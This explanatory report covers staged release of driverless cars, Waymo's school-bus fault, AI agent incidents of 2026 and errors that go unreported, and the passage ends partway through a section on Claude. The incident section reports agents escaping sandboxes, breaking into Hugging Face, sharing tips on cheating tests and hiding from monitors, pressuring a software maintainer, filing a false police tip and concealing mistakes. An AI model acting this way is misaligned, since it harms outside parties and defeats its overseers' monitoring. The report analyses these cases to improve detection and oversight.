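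## Driverless cars: expanding on the record of past trips

Driverless taxis went into service before anyone could show by testing alone that they were safe enough. Developers started with small fleets and added cars and cities as the record of safe driving grew. This approach, called staged release, combines certification with incident response. Limited use provides the evidence for approving wider use, and a fault in a small fleet does less harm before engineers fix it.

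### Why test drives are not enough

Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95 percent confidence, according to the formula for failure-free testing. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's driverless cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had covered about 1.3 million miles when the report was published.

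Even safe cars will eventually have fatal crashes, and a comparison that allows for them takes much longer. If driverless cars were 20 percent safer than people, researchers would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same hundred cars, for an 80 percent chance of showing it. If the cars were only 5 percent safer, they would need 215 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

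Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and that some uncertainty would remain no matter how they tested. They recommended pilot studies before widespread use, along with regulations that change as evidence comes in.

### How far a safe record can be stretched

The RAND figures concern the failure rate over all future driving, but an operator deciding whether to run its fleet for another month needs only a good chance that nothing will go wrong in that month.

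Suppose the operator knows nothing about the cars' failure rate per trip and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaged over those values, the chance of completing n trips without a failure is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of completing 2n trips is 1/(2n + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that cars with n clean trips behind them will complete another n:

chance of n more trips without a failure = (n + 1) / (2n + 1)

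After n clean trips, where n is large, the chance of completing another n without a failure is about one half. Littlewood and Strigini gave a program the same chance of running another 1,000 hours after 1,000 clean hours. The chance of completing another 10n trips without a failure is only 9 percent. After a million clean trips, the chance of no failure stays at or above 95 percent for only about the next 53,000 trips.

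Engineers know something about a car before it carries anyone. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how much this knowledge helps. Their method starts from the engineers' confidence that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. If there is such a fault, the method assumes a worst-case failure rate, which is low enough for the fault to have stayed hidden so far but high enough that it could cause accidents on future trips.

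For example, suppose engineers are 82 percent confident that there is no such fault, and the cars then complete n trips without an accident. In the worst case, a faulty system would have had about a 48 percent chance of doing the same, so the clean record raises the engineers' confidence from 82 to about 91 percent. Even if there is a fault, the cars have a 48 percent chance of completing another n trips without an accident. The overall chance of no accident in the next n trips is therefore 95 percent, compared with about 50 percent for an operator with no prior knowledge.

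The table gives the prior confidence that engineers need for other cases:

| Future trips compared with past trips | For a 90% chance of no accident | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth as many | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| The same number | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times as many | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times as many | 89% | 95% | 99% |

In the last row, the prior confidence is almost the same as the confidence sought, so the safe record adds very little. An operator that wants to expand a hundredfold in one step is relying on what it believed before the first trip.

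A safe driving record also supports a shorter period of future driving when the fleet is growing. With 92 percent prior confidence, a year of safe driving by a fleet of constant size supports five more years with 95 percent confidence. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, a safe year supports only about 17 more months, because the larger fleet makes more trips each month.

Slower growth limits how many more accidents happen while engineers are responding to a fault, though it does not remove the fault and may not reduce the number of trips before the first accident. Suppose a fault causes one accident in a million trips and takes eight weeks to find and fix. A fleet making 10,000 trips a day would probably have no further accident in that time, while a fleet making a million trips a day would have about 56.

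### When the record stops counting

Bishop and colleagues think their method suits vehicles such as driverless trucks in a mine, where the surroundings are simple and engineers avoid changing the software. They do not expect anyone to be very confident that a car for city traffic is free of dangerous faults. Engineers can instead start from a belief that accidents will be very rare, but this works only for early operation. In one example, the engineers are 80 percent confident that the cars will have no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres. They could then plan to drive three times as far as the cars already had, with a 90 percent chance of no accident. This approximation holds for roughly the first million kilometres.

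The calculation also assumes that the car and how it is used stay the same. A summer record is poor evidence of safety in winter, and the old record applies to a new software version only if engineers can show that the change made the car no less safe. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends the method to new conditions, but engineers must first state how confident they are that the new conditions are at least as safe as the old ones, and they cannot get that figure from the record itself.

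A single early accident destroys the confidence that the method had built up. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable, because an accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be alarming in a car meant to have fewer than one per 100 million kilometres. They also warn that repairs to a machine-learning system may make its failure rate fluctuate rather than steadily fall. Once a large fleet has had enough accidents to count, researchers can use ordinary statistics instead, as they already can for injuries involving Waymo's cars.

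### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, regularly publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
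|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The Waymo figures come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires after crashes, and they include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police records for passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo adjusts the human figures to account for its cars driving more in some parts of each city than in others. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this second adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

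The result for serious crashes is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Three is a small number, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap. Even if Waymo was lucky and would normally have had nine such crashes, that would still be about 85 percent fewer than human drivers.

The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. Waymo's total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that calculation assumed no deaths. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance at the national rate, too few for a useful comparison. Waymo's published table also groups deaths with serious injuries.

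The comparison has other limits. It covers only surface streets, so it doesn't show how safe the cars are on freeways. The human average includes drunk and tired drivers, so a careful driver would do better than that average. Waymo leaves a crash out of the serious category if it cannot obtain the police report in time. The company also changed its software during those miles, so the current version has driven only part of the distance.

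Outsiders can check Waymo's crash counts against federal reports, but they cannot calculate its competitors' crash rates. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, and its competitors do not.

A crash record also leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. Some records count the failures of a car's safety monitor without separating braking for no reason from missing a real danger. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when engineers try to interpret them cautiously.

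### The school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop for such buses and then drive past them.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, so some cars determined that they were blocking the school bus and should move. Like OpenAI's April update to ChatGPT, the release produced a fault by combining a new change with older behaviour. Waymo's earlier miles did not reveal the fault because the cars had not behaved this way before.

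The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo identified the cause in October and installed a patch in stages between 5 and 17 November. The process took eight weeks, during which thousands of cars shared the fault. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by the time it filed a recall covering them. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the fault was harmless. The school district in Austin, Texas, eventually counted 24 school bus violations. By the formula for failure-free testing, 24 passes without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 12 percent per pass. In one case, a car drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

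On 20 November, after recording 19 violations, about 1.5 a week, the district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. (Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025)). Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped at those times and whether it would file a recall (Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025)). On 5 December, Waymo announced the recall but refused to suspend service, saying that its software fixes were sufficient (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)).

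The violations continued. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of the first 19 came after Waymo's letter of 5 November assuring the district that it had updated the software. Those five could have involved cars still waiting for the patch, which did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) puts the district's total at 24 by mid-January, and the delay in patching cannot explain that month's cases.

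Five more violations in eight weeks is a lower rate than before, but because of holidays, school was in session for only five or six of those weeks. The old rate would have produced about eight violations in that time, so the drop could easily be chance.

### What federal investigators found

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, examined one of the January cases. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

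The November patch was meant to stop cars from moving off when their software classified them as blocking a bus. It could not correct a wrong answer from a human assistant. The assistant was a safeguard, but in this case the car had acted correctly until the assistant intervened. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the same bus, so Waymo's car behaved no worse than they did. But a faulty rule or procedure can affect a whole fleet, whereas human drivers make mistakes separately.

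In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, which is still open, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the patch was adequate and what caused the later violations. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the patch. This is strong evidence that the patch did not solve the whole problem. It does not show that the patch made things worse, because NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents or how often the cars met stopped school buses. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

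Waymo responded more cautiously to two other faults in 2026. Some cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, and NHTSA records that Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April while it worked on a repair. Others could enter closed construction zones on freeways, and Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a fix, according to NHTSA. Reversing part of a staged release in this way protects people before engineers fully understand a fault. A pause around school hours would have done the same in Austin, though it would have removed about eight hours of service each school day.

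Faults have continued to appear as the fleet has grown. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* on 30 November that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo's cars appear to be much safer than human drivers on average, but in particular situations they still make mistakes that few human drivers would make.

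### What AI developers can borrow

Developers of general-purpose AI can also release a system in stages, but they often take much larger steps. Suppose a developer gives a new chatbot to 1 percent of its users for a week and then to everyone, so that the second week brings about 100 times as much use. According to the table from Bishop and colleagues, the developer would need about 95 percent confidence before the trial began to have a 95 percent chance of getting through the second week without a serious failure. Several smaller steps would give the developer time to find a fault while fewer people were exposed to it.

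Developers can also copy Waymo's practice of narrowing what a system may do. If an AI agent starts sending messages to the wrong people, its developer can remove its access to email and leave its other functions running. This is easier than repairing the model, and often less disruptive than rolling it back, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

The statistics are harder to apply to general-purpose AI, because they depend on someone noticing and counting the failures. A car crash leaves damage, the car's sensors record it, and the law requires a report. The school-bus violations left no damage, but they were discovered partly because Austin's buses carried cameras. When a chatbot gives someone wrong tax advice, there is usually no independent record of the error.

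A driverless taxi's task is also much more stable than a chatbot's. Waymo decides which cities and roads its cars may use, so it knows when it is moving beyond its record. A chatbot has no such boundary, and a developer that turns it into an agent changes its task. Millions of safe conversations are weak evidence that the agent will handle files safely, just as miles on city streets are weak evidence of safety on freeways.

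Staged release also means that the first serious failure may happen in public. This risk is easier to justify for a car, because one crash can harm only the people in and around the vehicles involved. Some failures of general-purpose AI may have no such limit, so discovering them by accident would be unsafe even in a small first stage.

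## The AI agent incidents of 2026: detection and response

Staged release limits how many users a new fault can reach. But many of the worst known failures of AI agents in 2026 happened while developers were still training or testing the models. Agents broke into outside companies' computers, took over a public wiki and sent the police a false tip. The published accounts contain enough dates to show how long detection and repair took.

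The most fully documented incident took place in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report cover the ten weeks from the first warning sign to OpenAI's public disclosure.

### Ten weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI runs many training and test tasks in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent can reach. Many of the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they shared an internal server that supplied software packages. In May, some of them began leaving notes for one another on that server.

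The July break-in grew out of a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere, including at Hugging Face. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board during the incident, 93 percent were among those 198.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first note |
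|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking others for a missing file | 0 |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; around now, an internal team notices forbidden activity | 14 |
| 27 June | A security alarm sounds, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 46 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the server fails | 54 |
| 7 July | Security tests resume | 56 |
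| 8 July | Agents are online again and rebuild the message board | 57 |
| 9 July | Agents break into a first outside system, an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal | 58 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | 60 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | 65 |
| 19 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to stop the test | 68 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible | 70 |

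How long OpenAI took to detect the problem depends on who is considered able to act on it. One team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, 54 days before the decisive alarm, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know what the team had seen. In its technical report, OpenAI says that responders to the June alarm traced it to agents using the server as a message board and a way into the network. Those responders could presumably have had the test stopped, so 46 days is probably the fairest figure. OpenAI spent the other 22 days before the decisive alarm misjudging the problem and attempting a repair that failed.

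Hugging Face announced the intrusion three days before OpenAI's decisive alarm. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which suggested that both companies were looking at the same attack.

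The alarm on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets and took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The response was faster than the three days OpenAI needed to recognise the flattering ChatGPT update, but a delay of hours may still be too long when software can act this quickly.

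The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents already had the correct answers to their tasks. They had read about the test online and wrongly believed that OpenAI would also check how they had found the answers, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

### Why the July repair did not hold

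On 5 July, OpenAI's security staff responded to a server that had stopped working under heavy agent activity. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known route to administrator access and built a replacement server. This also wiped the message board, which the leaders in charge had not known about. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming.

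The repair changed the server but did not address the underlying problem, which was the agents' behaviour. The agents still faced tasks they could not solve. OpenAI had also trained the research model behind most of the break-in while the earlier message board and internet access were available. Its later review found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the model's training runs. The replacement server had another flaw that nobody knew about, and agents with the same habits found it. The website filters in *Security Mindset* failed in much the same way.

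The measures that worked were cruder and didn't require anyone to guess which flaw the agents would use next. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym entirely, cut off outgoing network access from its research sandboxes and removed the package server from that environment. By 25 July, it had also stopped all training and use of the research model.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. It already monitored much of its training and internal coding work this way, but not these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. Such a warning might also have come too late for the Modal customer, whose application the agents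 had entered almost two days before they reached Hugging Face's production systems.

The new rules for responding to alarms may matter more. When one of the most severe alerts goes off, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, staff could let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. If the alert were rated severe enough, the new rule would require them to have good evidence that continuing was safe, a requirement the FAA did not have after the first 737 MAX crash.

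Monitoring a model's reasoning can detect misbehaviour only if the reasoning reveals it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning of its next model, Astra, could reveal about misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitors may therefore become less useful as its models become more capable.

Most of this timeline also relies on OpenAI's own account. The company brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, but limited their review to roughly the week around the breach. According to Nolan, the researchers had only a few days on site. The independent review therefore largely excluded the missed warnings of May and June, which matter most for judging how well OpenAI detects problems.

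### An alarm in London

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its own incident much faster. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models attempted practice hacking challenges. In ten of these runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

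This activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and ended every run within an hour of the alarm. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious had opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

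AISI was somewhat lucky to find out in three days, because it was not monitoring the test in real time and the alarm came from general security monitoring. It is now adding monitors that can block an action as it happens, and staff will have to justify giving a test internet access. It has also searched about 40,000 older transcripts, the records of what agents did in each run, for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

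Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These rates are very high, but they do not apply to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution.

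The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left. OpenAI's agents also shared discoveries this way. The formula for failure-free testing assumes that a failure in one run does not make a failure in the next more likely. When agents can leave each other instructions, one rare discovery can spread to many runs, so a lack of failures among isolated agents is little evidence of how a connected group will behave.

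### Incidents found in old records

Anthropic had to search its records to find out what its models had done. On 30 July, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports.

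Anthropic had found these three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some tests that also had internet access. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR found a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

The company then searched 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. At one minute per transcript, one person would need about 85 working years to do Claude's part of the review, so the company had to use a model. But Claude was judging the behaviour of other Claude models and may share their blind spots, so it could have missed serious incidents even in a search this large.

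Anthropic notified the affected organisations. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused outside security tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests and temporarily stopped some training. It also built a filter that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the filter blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This could cut detection time from months to seconds for behaviour the filter recognises.

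In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, some of them on US government websites. Claude had run commands on a server with a basic security flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world effect.

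On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had already released, was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police form. In the tip, it claimed to recall someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police then found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

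Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and it is changing how it trains its models.

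Nothing came of this tip, but the police alone could not have recognised the problem, because a false tip from a model looks much like one from a person. If the website had forwarded it, detectives might have spent days on it without learning where it came from.

### The wiki that OpenAI did not mention

Another OpenAI incident became public only because outsiders revealed it. For roughly two months, agents used DseWiki, a mostly dormant German-language programming wiki, to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. Nolan reports that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. About half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI.

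The wiki's moderators noticed and began deleting pages in June but could not stop the agents. One agent responded by posting directions to a backup page. The activity ended suddenly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site. The researchers took this as a sign that employees had found out and shut the agents down. If so, the fix worked, but the public heard nothing about it.

OpenAI confirmed the incident in September, after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It did not say when it had learned of the incident, so its time to detection is unknown. The direct harm was mostly thousands of unwanted pages and the moderators' wasted time. OpenAI's silence may have done more damage, because other developers could have used an early account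 to check their own agents for the same behaviour.

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). The earliest had occurred about 11 months before, in October 2025. Models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use and uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. OpenAI also adopted deadlines for disclosing future incidents.

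AISI's case was the only one of these in which an alarm stopped the agents within days of their first unsanctioned action. However, a list of known incidents over-represents developers that search their records and publish what they find, because a company that never looked would appear to have had none.

### Poor security or capable agents?

Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic precautions could have prevented many of these incidents. Plenty of evidence supports this view. OpenAI gave many separate tasks the same login to the package server, left its best monitors off and let the test continue after the June alarm. Anthropic's security tests were connected to the internet by mistake. Ordinary safeguards often worked where they were in place. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and the spam filter caught the false tip. That tip came from a small model, so this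 kind of failure does not require an unusually capable one.

OpenAI later tested how often its models attack computer systems outside their task when they have the instructions and software that customers normally get. These protections could reduce the models' tendency to attack more than a hundredfold. But developers run so many tests that even a reduction this large could leave many attacks. If the rate fell from one run in ten to one in 1,000, for example, 100,000 runs would still produce 100 attacks.

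Some AI executives and safety researchers, including Anthropic's chief executive, fear that the Hugging Face break-in was only the beginning and that agents will keep finding routes nobody foresaw. David Krueger, who studies AI at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that the next time will be different "because the AI is going to be smarter". In the Platformer column *A big week for AI denialism*, a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the break-in implied.

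The best evidence for this view is that OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and agents still got out by combining unknown flaws. After OpenAI closed one route, the agents quickly found another. AISI saw some agents go beyond their task even when they had instructions for solving it as intended. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 still attacked after the company edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior".

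Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the cause was "a combination" of weak controls and unexpectedly fast progress. That seems right, though the security experts have the better explanation of these particular incidents, since in nearly every one a simple precaution would have prevented the harm or ended it sooner. But people identified most of those precautions only after the incidents. For example, Anthropic's list of forbidden actions was sensible but left out forms.

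Developers do not have to foresee every route an agent might take if they block all access by default and allow only what a task needs. But blocking access makes some tests less realistic. AISI allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it, and a model tested without it may seem less dangerous than it is. The institute now wants finer controls that preserve some realism. Even strict controls can contain unknown flaws, as OpenAI's did, so someone still has to watch the agents and be ready to stop them.

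### Harm before release

In most of these cases, people outside the company were exposed before release, often because of the testing itself, although certification and incident response both usually treat release as the start of public exposure. Security testers ask a model to attack something, and they switch off safeguards to learn the most it can do. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is probably true of the break-ins, but the false police tip came from a test of everyday tasks on web pages.

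This complicates the case for more testing before release, because ruling out a rare failure can take millions of runs, and each run is risky if the agents can reach real systems. Simulated tools avoid much of this risk if the simulation is cut off from the internet, but Anthropic's partner mistakenly believed that it was running such a simulation.

Drug regulators face a similar problem, so they require approval before a trial begins as well as before the drug goes on sale. A comparable rule for AI would require developers to show, before training or testing a highly capable agent, that their sandbox, monitoring and plan for stopping a test were adequate. Approval at release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, and it would never have applied to the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI did not intend to release it.

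## Errors that users do not notice or report

Anthropic found most of its serious agent incidents of 2026 by searching old records. An attack on a company's website stands out in those records, but a wrong answer in an ordinary conversation usually doesn't. If a chatbot tells someone they owe $50 more tax than they do, the record contains a question, a fluent answer and perhaps a thank-you, but no obvious sign of the error.

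A developer that relies on user reports can fix an error only if someone notices and reports it and the developer believes the report. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 errors of one kind. If users notice 30 percent of them and report 10 percent of those, and staff accept half of the reports as genuine, the developer learns of 15 errors. It would also learn of 15 if the chatbot made 100,000 errors and users noticed 0.3 percent of them, so the developer can infer little about the number of errors from the number of reports.

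### What people miss

People often ask a chatbot about a subject because they know little about it, which makes it hard for them to judge the answer. Experts can judge better, but they miss many errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos and asked experts to check it. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct outputs. Noticing an error also had little effect on whether they revised their own ratings, which they did for 21 percent of ratings where the system was wrong and 17 percent where it was right.

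Wrong advice can also make experts worse at their own work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones. The suggestions were simulated, so these figures may not apply to a real product.

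*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, found a smaller effect. Medical experts dropped a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. But the AI was right in some of the 560, so the experts must have followed wrong advice more than 7 percent of the times they received it.

Careful review removes many errors. According to *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing. The reviewer's experience may also matter. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted this,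 but the least experienced left it in.

Checking and reporting also take effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI tool to help write 7,545 notes during a two-month pilot. They filled in an evaluation for only 356 of them, or 4.7 percent, although the project was meant to find safety problems. They may have corrected errors in many of the other notes without reporting them, which would protect the patients but leave the developer unaware of the errors.

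Some errors harm a person who never sees the conversation. If a landlord asks a chatbot to rank applications and it misreads someone's income, the landlord has no reason to complain, and the rejected applicant doesn't know what happened. Other errors cause harm only after many years. Someone who plans for retirement using a wrong pension figure may discover the shortfall 20 years later, when the model is no longer in use and nobody remembers where the figure came from.

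### Horizon and the reports nobody believed

Users of Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, noticed and reported its errors for years, but the Post Office did not believe them.

The Post Office began installing the Horizon IT system in its branches in about September 1999 and finished by early 2002. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, knew before the roll-out that the system could show losses or gains that did not exist. The postmasters who ran the branches began to complain almost as soon as it arrived. The Post Office held them liable for the losses it showed and, in the inquiry's words, "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

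Between 2000 and the autumn of 2013, the Post Office used Horizon data to prosecute postmasters and other branch workers in England and Wales for theft, fraud and false accounting. Prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland brought similar cases, some of them later. The inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence, and that another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted. The Post Office also suspended thousands of postmasters. By mid-2025, about 10,000 people were eligible to claim compensation. Families attribute at least 13 suicides to Horizon. The inquiry could not establish a connection but considers one a real possibility.

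Horizon's errors were easy to misread because a false shortfall looks like theft. The person reporting the fault was also the obvious suspect and had a reason to blame the computer. Lawyers probably told many defendants that pleading guilty to false accounting would make prison less likely. Those guilty pleas could then have looked like evidence that the accounts were right.

In 2019, a High Court judge accepted in full the main arguments about Horizon made by a group of about 555 claimants. This was 20 years after the roll-out began. Some Fujitsu staff knew of the problem from the start, and the inquiry found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that Horizon could produce such errors, so it would be misleading to call the 20 years the time to detection. In July, Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the inquiry's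 remaining five volumes, which cover the events in order, were still some months from publication.

An estimate of the harm an error does before it is fixed therefore has to include the time the organisation takes to accept a report. The Post Office could have shortened that time by letting someone independent compare complaints from different branches. Each postmaster could see only their own branch's accounts, but the same unexplained shortfall in many branches would have pointed to the software.

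### A month of worse answers from Claude

AI developers can also mistake a fault for something else without meaning to deny it. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain that its answers had become worse or inconsistent. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), this looked at first like normal variation.

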